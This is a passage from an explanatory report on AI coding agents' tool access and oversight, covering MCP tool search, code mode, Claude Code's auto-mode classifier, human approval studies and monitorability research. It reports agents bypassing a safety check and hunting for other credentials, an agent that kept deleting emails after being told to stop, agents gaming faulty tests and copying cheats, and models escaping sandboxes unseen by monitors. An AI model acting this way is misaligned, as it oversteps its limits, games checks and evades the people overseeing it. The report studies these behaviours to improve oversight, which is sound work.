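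The agent also needs access rights, and a mistake in setting them up can be hard to notice. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make a small change to a GitHub repository. In one configuration, they had accidentally given the MCP server the name of its credential instead of the credential, so GitHub refused every call. The agent did what it could without GitHub and reported partial success. The run's cost looked normal, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the problem. With this run counted as a failure, over 40% of the money spent on MCP runs produced no completed work. After the researchers fixed the credential and repeated the run, the figure was 12.9%.

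A successful tool call can also cause problems if it returns too much text. At roughly four characters per token, a 10-megabyte log file is about 2.5 million tokens, more than twice what fits in Claude Fable 5's context window.

Sometimes the service doesn't offer the operation the agent needs. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, describe an agent that had to order an iPad through the business platform ServiceNow. It found the iPad in the catalogue, but none of its tools could place an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task.

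### Loading descriptions only when needed

Tool descriptions take up a lot of space. Anthropic describes an agent connected to five services with 58 tools. GitHub's 35 tools take up about 26,000 tokens, Slack's 11 take up 21,000, and the other 12 bring the total to 55,000. Over a job of 20 steps, the model therefore reads 1.1 million tokens of tool descriptions (20 × 55,000).

Tool search avoids most of this. The developer marks most tools as deferred, and the scaffold initially loads only a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps a few tools that the agent uses constantly. In the logout case, the model might search for "server logs". The search compares these words with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools, and the scaffold then loads the full descriptions of the three to five best matches, about 3,000 tokens. The model can then call one of them as usual. The search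 adds one step, so the model reads at most 21 × 3,500 = 73,500 tokens of descriptions, 93% less than before.

Providers discount repeated text, so the savings in money are smaller. At the two rates mentioned earlier, sending the whole list 20 times would cost the same as sending 86,000 or 358,000 new tokens. The list would still occupy over a quarter of a 200,000-token context window, but less than 6% of a one-million-token window.

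Tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1% on Anthropic's internal MCP tests with large tool collections. It eliminated about half of Opus 4's failures and about two fifths of Opus 4.5's. Moving from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without tool search added 30.5 points, more than tool search added to either model. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or tools in these tests, so it's hard to know how well the results would apply to an ordinary set of tools.

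Long lists did much less harm in an experiment by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models either only the relevant tool descriptions or a list of 128. With ordinary tool calls, the long list lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. However, the added tools came from unrelated fields and should have been easy to rule out. A long list is probably more harmful when many of its tools look alike.

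Searching can also be worse than reading the whole list. When the same models had to search a set of files for the descriptions, the extra tools lowered accuracy by 32 points. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) found that an automatic search for likely tools returned everything a task needed 65% of the time in a collection of 200 tools, but only 44% of the time in one of 2,000. But agents that could run the search themselves, and try again if it failed, completed nine out of ten tasks with 2,000 tools. Agents that had to load all 2,000 descriptions completed none, because the list overflowed the context window.

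### One script in place of many calls

Tool search reduces the space that tool descriptions take up in the context window, but it doesn't shorten the tools' results. With ordinary calls, an agent checking whether logouts follow restarts has to request the logs for each restart separately, and the model reads every line. Programmatic tool calling, also known as code mode, lets the model write a short program that makes all the requests. The scaffold turns each tool into a function that the program can use and runs the program in a sandbox. The program fetches the logs, counts the logouts in the minute after each restart, and prints the totals, which are the only results that enter the context window. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a version that combines code mode with tool search, in which the agent looks for tools after reading the request and then writes one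 program for the whole job.

On complex research tasks at Anthropic, this method cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on two benchmarks rose by only three to five points. Mintlify's *Advanced tool use*, a guide to Anthropic's features, reports larger gains for web research. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 61.6% when it could filter search results in code before reading them. It had the same access to the web both times, so the gain came from how it handled the results.

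The method depends on the model's ability to write working code. On 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark, Patel, Sen and colleagues found that 11 of their 14 models did at least as well with scripts as with ordinary calls, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote the symbols for a line break instead of starting a new line. Averaged over all 14 models, scripts did slightly worse, at 77.0% compared with 78.6%. But the tools in this test only repeated the model's inputs, so there were no long results to filter, and filtering them is the main advantage of scripts.

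Scripts had a clearer advantage in tasks with many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could make 70 ordinary calls in a single response without leaving any out, but it never completed a set of 100. With a script, it completed all 100 every time.

Rai's experiment comes closest to separating the two remedies. It uses a simulated company with 42 tools, and Rai published the analysis plan before the main test. Three open-weight models attempted the same 119 tasks in several set-ups. In some set-ups, a small additional model selected the likely tools in advance, so the agent read only a short list. The last column shows agents that searched for tools themselves and then wrote a script.

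| Model | All tools, ordinary calls | Short list, ordinary calls | Short list, script | Own search, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 67.2% | 55.5% |

Shortening the tool list helped only Nemotron, the weakest of the three models, while replacing ordinary calls with scripts helped all of them. For the two stronger models, long results therefore seem to have been more of a problem than long descriptions. Scripts may also have helped because a program adds up figures more reliably than a model does by reading them. Agents that searched for tools and wrote scripts used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than agents with all the tools and ordinary calls. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

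Telling the model what each tool returns had a larger effect than the short list did. In the main test, the tool descriptions included this information, for instance whether the result is a list or a single record. Without it, the success rate of the agents in the last column fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron, and both did far worse than with ordinary calls. Qwen lost less than two points. A model that makes one call at a time can look at the result before deciding what to do with it, but a model that writes a script has to decide before seeing the result. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, and many real services may not offer anything as good.

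### The same access in a different format

An agent can connect to a service through MCP tools or, for many services, through a command-line program that it runs from a terminal. Models have seen many examples of such commands in training. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, tested whether the format itself matters. They gave six models the same actions, once as MCP tools and once as commands, in three simulated settings: a household, an online shop and a science laboratory.

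The largest difference was 36.6 points, in the household, where Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with MCP tools and 56.7% with commands. But in the shop, the same model scored 4.9 points higher with MCP tools. Over all 18 combinations of model and setting, MCP did better in eight and commands in ten, with a median difference of about four points. The scores of DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, never differed by more than four points between the two formats. Format can therefore greatly affect a particular model's score, but neither format is better in general.

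The same goes for cost. In the GitHub task that Alier Forment and colleagues used, MCP runs cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as command-line runs with the same model and scaffold. The choice of scaffold affected cost more consistently. The two scaffolds, out of seven, that did not support MCP completed every run at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of the cost of the other five, even when those five also used only the command line.

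### Access to actions that the agent lacked

Differences are much larger when one set of tools allows something that another does not. Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow gave agents 729 office tasks on three business platforms. The agents used publicly available MCP servers, a web browser, or a terminal from which they could send requests directly to the platform. The table shows the share of tasks they completed.

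| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |

Replacing the MCP tools with a terminal added 35 to 40 points, whereas the best and worst models with the same kind of access differed by at most 11 points. All four were frontier models, so a larger difference in capability between models could have mattered more.

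Narrow tools, rather than MCP itself, limited the agents. On ServiceNow, the MCP server offered 83 tools, each for one kind of operation, and agents completed at most 18.5% of the tasks. On ERPNext, a system for managing a business's records, agents completed more than half of the tasks with seven general tools that could read and change any record. Bechard and colleagues then gave agents a single general tool that could send any request to the platform, which closed nearly the entire gap with the terminal. A developer who wants agents to do more on such a platform should therefore check what the existing tools can do before adding more.

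Giving agents both a terminal and a browser helped less than one might expect. With Sonnet on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent could not, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent could not. An agent that always chose the better of the two would have completed 89.1% of the tasks. But Sonnet with both completed 72.1%, slightly fewer than with the terminal alone, because it often used the browser for jobs that the terminal did better. Opus 4.6 improved from 79.1% to 83.0% when it had both. Wider access therefore helps more when a model can choose well between tools, although it also exposes agents to more text that may contain malicious instructions.

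### Better models with the same tools

MCP-Atlas, a benchmark from Scale AI, shows how far models have improved at using tools that are already connected. It has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026, *MCP-Atlas*). For each task, the agent receives 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them, but the request names none. Almost all tasks require tools from at least two servers.

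In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on online advertising and for the date and location of the user's most successful campaign. GLM-4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in the wrong database and gave up. GPT-5 found it in the user's Notion workspace. A judge model compares each answer with a list of facts it should contain and gives full, half or no credit for each fact. The agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit.

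Muse Spark 1.1 now leads Scale AI's leaderboard with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%. Claude Opus 5 scores 85.8%, 16 points higher than Opus 4.5 (69.8%) with the same tools. The test conditions also affect the scores. Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% before Scale AI changed the judge, started retrying calls after temporary errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls.

Bandi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to diagnose about 6,900 failures by 20 somewhat older models. It attributed 36.7% to tool use, such as calling the wrong tool, giving it bad inputs or making no call. The other 63.3% were failures of understanding or reasoning, most often stopping too early. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely stopped early, but a quarter of its failures came from combining correct results into a wrong answer.

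These figures limit what better tool handling could add to scores on this benchmark. Opus 4.7 failed 20.9% of the tasks, and 34.6% of those failures involved tool use, so eliminating the tool-use failures would raise its score by about seven points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed more often and had more trouble with tools, the same calculation gives 28 points. Cluttered context may also cause some of the reasoning failures, so tool search or scripts could prevent more failures than this calculation suggests. MCP-Atlas always supplies the tools a task needs, so it can't measure what an agent would gain from a new connection, such as the link to the server logs in the logout case.

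## Oversight designs and tests of how well they work

An agent connected to more systems can do more harm, so each new connection gives its supervisors more to check. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes some scaffolds with essentially no safety controls and others with several layers. Within one scaffold, a developer can usually choose between reviewing single actions, whole plans or finished work, and can have software do some of the reviewing.

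### Eight ways to check an agent

Developers can combine the designs in the table, and Claude Code offers some form of each.

| Design | What it covers | When it applies | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One command or edit | Just before it runs | The user |
| Approval of a plan | The intended approach | Before the agent edits anything | The user |
| Permission rules | A type of command | Whenever the command comes up | The user or an administrator, in advance |
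| Sandbox | Everything a command can reach | While the command runs | Software, within limits that someone set earlier |
| Automated check | One action | Just before it runs | A second model |
| Live interruption | Whatever the user notices | While the agent works | The user |
| Question from the agent | A choice the agent can't settle | When the agent asks | The user |
| Review of finished work | Code changes, test results, logs | After the agent stops | A person or another model |

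Approval of each action, which looks like the strictest of these designs, relies on the user to work out what a command would do, because the permission prompt usually shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Weak user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt had not made the effects clear. Incident reports leave out the accidents that a prompt prevented, so they can't show how well prompts work overall.

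Plan approval moves the decision earlier. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, an agent in Claude Code's plan mode can read files and run commands to explore, but normally can't edit the source until the user accepts its plan. The user can also send the plan back or rewrite parts of it. In the logout case, reviewing the plan would give the developer a good chance to notice that no step restarts the server.

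A plan doesn't show what the agent will do when a step fails, and several incidents that Anthropic describes began with a failed step. In one, from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent retried with a setting that skips the check.

Permission rules determine in advance which commands an agent may run. A rule that allows one test command gives the agent little freedom, while a rule that allows any Python program lets it do almost anything. Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do without anyone having to judge each command, but according to Anthropic they take a lot of upkeep, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. For example, cutting off a sandbox's network access protects the live database but also prevents the agent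 from reading the hosting company's logs.

Live interruption only works if the user is watching and the agent stops when told. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and carried on when told to stop. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that those who watch an agent's output may read its permission prompts less closely, but leaves this as a hypothesis for later research.

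A review of finished work can cover everything the agent did, but only if the reviewer looks at the work itself. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, warns against "summary substitution", in which people read the agent's summary instead of the code changes, tests and logs.

### One action through auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 launch post, describes it as a safer alternative to turning off all permission checks. The mode has since become the default for interactive sessions.

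Suppose the agent in the logout case has found the cause and wants to move users' sessions from the server's memory into a database. It edits the session code, then asks to run a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, on the live system. Claude Code first checks whether the developer's deny, ask or allow rules cover the command. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python programs, because commands that matched them would skip its check.

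If no rule applies, Claude Code approves actions that only read something or edit a file in the project folder. It approved the agent's change to the session code for this reason, and the developer can inspect or undo that change later through version control. Nearly everything else, including the migration, goes to the classifier, a second model that decides whether to block it.

The classifier reads the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't read tool results either, which keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching it. In Anthropic's tests, letting the classifier read both explanations and tool results made it worse at catching overreach. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous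 actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first answer is to block, and in it the classifier reasons about the same material before deciding. The default list of actions to block includes migrations of live systems. The developer asked for a fix to the logouts but never mentioned the live database, so the classifier blocks the command.

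Along with the refusal, the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might test the migration on a local copy and leave the live one to the developer. If it keeps trying, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in the session, and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the prompted action. In a run with nobody to ask, Claude Code used to stop at this point. Now the action doesn't run, and the agent continues with its other work.

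The classifier also applies instructions that the developer gives during the session. If the developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code even where its default rules would allow them. But it finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it, just as it could remove the instruction about the payments code. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force. Approvals need to be specific. Telling the agent that it can force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, lifts the block only if the message also names the branch.

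Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent and look like a user's request. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, and the work before the subagent's report reaches the main agent.

### How often the classifier was wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
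|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 10,000 harmless actions came from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked by mistake, an agent would reach 20 mistaken blocks only after about 5,000 actions, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. So if auto mode pauses, it is probably because the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks, or because the classifier lacks information about the developer's systems.

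The 17% is the more worrying figure, since it comes from actions Claude actually attempted and that staff had refused or later flagged. It is also imprecise, because about nine misses out of 52 is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

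Anthropic judged auto mode to be much better than having no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. Later in the year, the company tested how many people review actions that carefully.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

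The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, so the remaining counts can be calculated.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, but 76 points more than a person alone.

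Human review adds even less than the testers' low catch rate would suggest. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, whereas at their overall catch rate they would have caught about 16. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest evidence so far for approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed that command at random. If the placement wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

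Approval fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' failure to catch dangerous commands. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six of these commands. If all testers had stayed as alert as they were at the beginning, they would have caught about 17% of dangerous commands overall, instead of about 14%.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. A developer who knows which database holds the customers' records is more likely to recognise a command that would delete it, and has more reason to stop it. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The results also don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is meaningful only alongside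 a low rate of mistaken blocks, such as the 0.4% from March.

### When people catch more

People did much better in an independent experiment by Yan, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group first set separate rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

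| | Approve every action | Model decides some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that approved every action stopped about 60% of the overreach, while testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 14% of dangerous commands. Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they often had reason to refuse. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester might approve dozens of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one. The kinds of action also differed, so the figures aren't a direct comparison of the two groups' alertness.

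The model in the second group had flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants still approved 46% of them. Passing a doubtful action to a person is therefore a much weaker safeguard than blocking it.

The third group did worst, although its members had written their own rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they then approved 67% of the overreach they saw. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Setting up the rules also took up much of the time saved by having fewer prompts, and the difference in total time between this group and the first was not statistically reliable. Yan added some participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, which slightly weakens the comparison.

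A scaffold can also request approval too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and uses a model, not tests on people, to argue that sending more actions to a person for review can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a job has 200 actions, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the scaffold requests approval for every action, the user catches about 8% of the dangerous ones. If it requests approval for only 20, and these include 89% of the dangerous ones, the user catches about 15%. Blocking all 20 automatically would stop 89% of the dangerous actions, but also any harmless ones among the 20.

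### Approval and harm in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading, though a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. People also reject plans for reasons other than safety, such as preferring a different approach, but the rejection rate shows that they do use this kind of review. Claude presents a plan once per job, in ordinary language, and the plan is easy to change because the agent hasn't edited anything yet.

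Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

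This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. Attempts that the classifier blocked may also lead to flags, which would fill the auto-mode group with sessions in which nothing happened. The result is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

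Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic with artificial attacks. After Apollo Research found weaknesses, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had held back, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to mislead agents with hostile text and never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness, because attacks on Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks turned off. The same test suggests that an automated reviewer matters more for a model that is easier to mislead. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

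### Judging a command by what it does

Auto mode's classifier and a person at a permission prompt share the weakness of judging a command largely by its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command to clean up and rebuild a project can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command uses.

Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a reviewing model a short report on what changed, which files the command read and whether it tried to connect to anything. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. In one test, the user asked for a database migration that would also have deleted three tables. Auto mode let the migration run, but Caper's reviewer detected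 that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user wanted.

Wu and colleagues compared the two designs inside Claude Code, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier in both. On 682 development tasks that could easily lead to harm, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode's own check and 10.0% with Caper in its place. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% and 6.9%. Auto mode's rates could be quite different with Anthropic's own models, so the comparison between the designs is more informative than the rates themselves.

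Making a reviewer stricter does not solve the problem, because a stricter reviewer also blocks harmless commands. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless version with the same request and the same command. A reviewing model that read the whole conversation but had no report on the command's effects blocked 62% of the harmless versions. With the report, it blocked 1%. The extra step added about half a second per approved command.

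Letting the agent undo its mistakes worked less well. Another system in the comparison showed the agent what each command had changed and left it to reverse any damage. Harm remained in 35% of the hidden-harm tasks, mostly because the agent never tried to undo it. Some harm also can't be undone, such as when a command sends a password somewhere. Caper has a similar limit because it can only reverse changes inside its own copy. A tool that behaves differently on a second run could also still do harm.

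### Is it enough to reject bad work?

When several agents work on the same project, a reviewer's decision about one agent's work also affects the other agents, because they can see that work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

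When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the result. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code and accept or reject it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who next saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated.

Agents probably copied the rejected code because the record still showed a method that worked. That code passed all the tests, while an honest agent could find no solution that did. Copying fell from 96% to a still high 68% when a note in the record said that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance.

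Rejection served its main purpose in this experiment, since almost no cheating got past the reviewer. If the same reviewer had checked the 59 new cheats with the same accuracy, it would probably have stopped all of them, though they would still have wasted work and required more reviewing. But with a reviewer as unreliable as Anthropic's testers, every extra attempt would give bad work another good chance of getting through.

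Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already labelled it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and suggests that researchers test whether removing rejected work from the shared record stops the copying. Passing on less of the history may also help. After an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% seen when there had been no earlier cheat.

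Most of these agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks had the same kind of fault. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the design of the review, although Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

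### Models that are harder to monitor

Automated checks also depend on how much an agent's behaviour reveals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, calls this monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors usually read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

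In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. This ability leaves less for a monitor to read. Recent models could also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

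Another test is more relevant to auto mode because the monitor saw only actions. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

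These results don't show that auto mode is getting worse at its everyday job, because AISI measured what models can do when instructed to escape, whereas most of the incidents Anthropic describes involve an agent that went too far while trying to help and hid nothing. The results matter more for the future of auto mode's design. Anthropic argues that a monitor of written reasoning could catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intent. If models write down less of their reasoning, such a monitor will catch less, and oversight will depend more on judging actions. AISI's test suggests that judging actions is also getting harder when a model tries to evade the monitor.

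### Freeing attention or removing a check

A design frees a person's attention if something else does the checking or if the action can no longer do much harm. A sandbox does this, as does a narrow rule for one test command. Auto mode also does this for dangerous commands, unless the user is far more careful than Anthropic's testers were.

A broad allow rule prevents just as many interruptions, but it removes the check without replacing it. Osmani calls it "permission laundering" when approval fatigue leads people to give an agent much wider access than it needs. Reading only the agent's summary similarly removes the check on finished work. The "ask" rules in Yan's experiment instead kept people in charge of most decisions but did not help them decide well.

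Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. In the logout case, the agent might otherwise have asked whether some users should have to log in again after a restart for security reasons. The classifier can't replace that question, because it checks only whether an action is allowed. A developer who uses auto mode therefore has more reason to read the plan at the start.

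The classifier also doesn't check the quality of the work. A patch that passes every test but fails when the server restarts is an ordinary edit in the project folder, so it never reaches the classifier. For this kind of reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that teams treat code review and the approval of actions as separate checks. As in the earlier 60-minute example, dropping approvals saves no time if the final review takes that much longer.

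For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. In the logout case, the developer could add an ask rule for database commands and leave everything else to auto mode. The migration would then trigger one of the few permission prompts that afternoon. The developer could judge the migration better if the prompt also showed what it had changed in a trial run, as Caper's report does.

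## What records of deployed agents show

People who use agents for their own work choose the tasks, decide how closely to watch and change the settings when prompts annoy them. Records of this use can show how much freedom agents actually get. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and in agents that other companies have built on Claude. Anthropic's claim about a deployment overhang also comes from this paper.

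### How long agents work alone

Anthropic divided Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

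Anthropic argues that there is an overhang, meaning that existing models could already have handled longer work than users gave them. Turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic infers that users were also learning to trust the agent with longer work. It also cites the record of its own staff mentioned earlier, in which success on their hardest tasks doubled even as they intervened less often.

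Neither argument is conclusive. Users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so a sudden improvement could look gradual. Anthropic also says that Claude Code itself kept improving, and that gain would come from the scaffold rather than from trust. Claude judged whether the staff's sessions succeeded, and the staff may have intervened less simply because newer models made fewer mistakes. If so, people gave agents more autonomy about as fast as the models became able to use it, and the gap may not have been large.

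From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter again. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. The models had not become less able, so turn length evidently depends a good deal on who uses the agent and for what. The longest turns peaked in early January, so holiday projects may also have caused part of the earlier rise.

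METR's time horizon of nearly five hours counts human working time, while these turns are measured in the agent's running time, so the difference between them doesn't measure the overhang. An agent ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, and a 42-minute turn by the same agent could contain seven hours of human work. Running time also depends on the speed of the service. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, which shortens turns without reducing the agent's autonomy.

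The conditions also differ. METR's agents work without human input on tasks where failure has no consequences, while Claude Code's users split a job into several turns and interrupt the agent to redirect it. Those users may also want a success rate well above 50% before they leave an agent alone. A better test of the overhang would keep the same model, remove a restriction and check whether the agent still did good work.

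### Approving less and interrupting more

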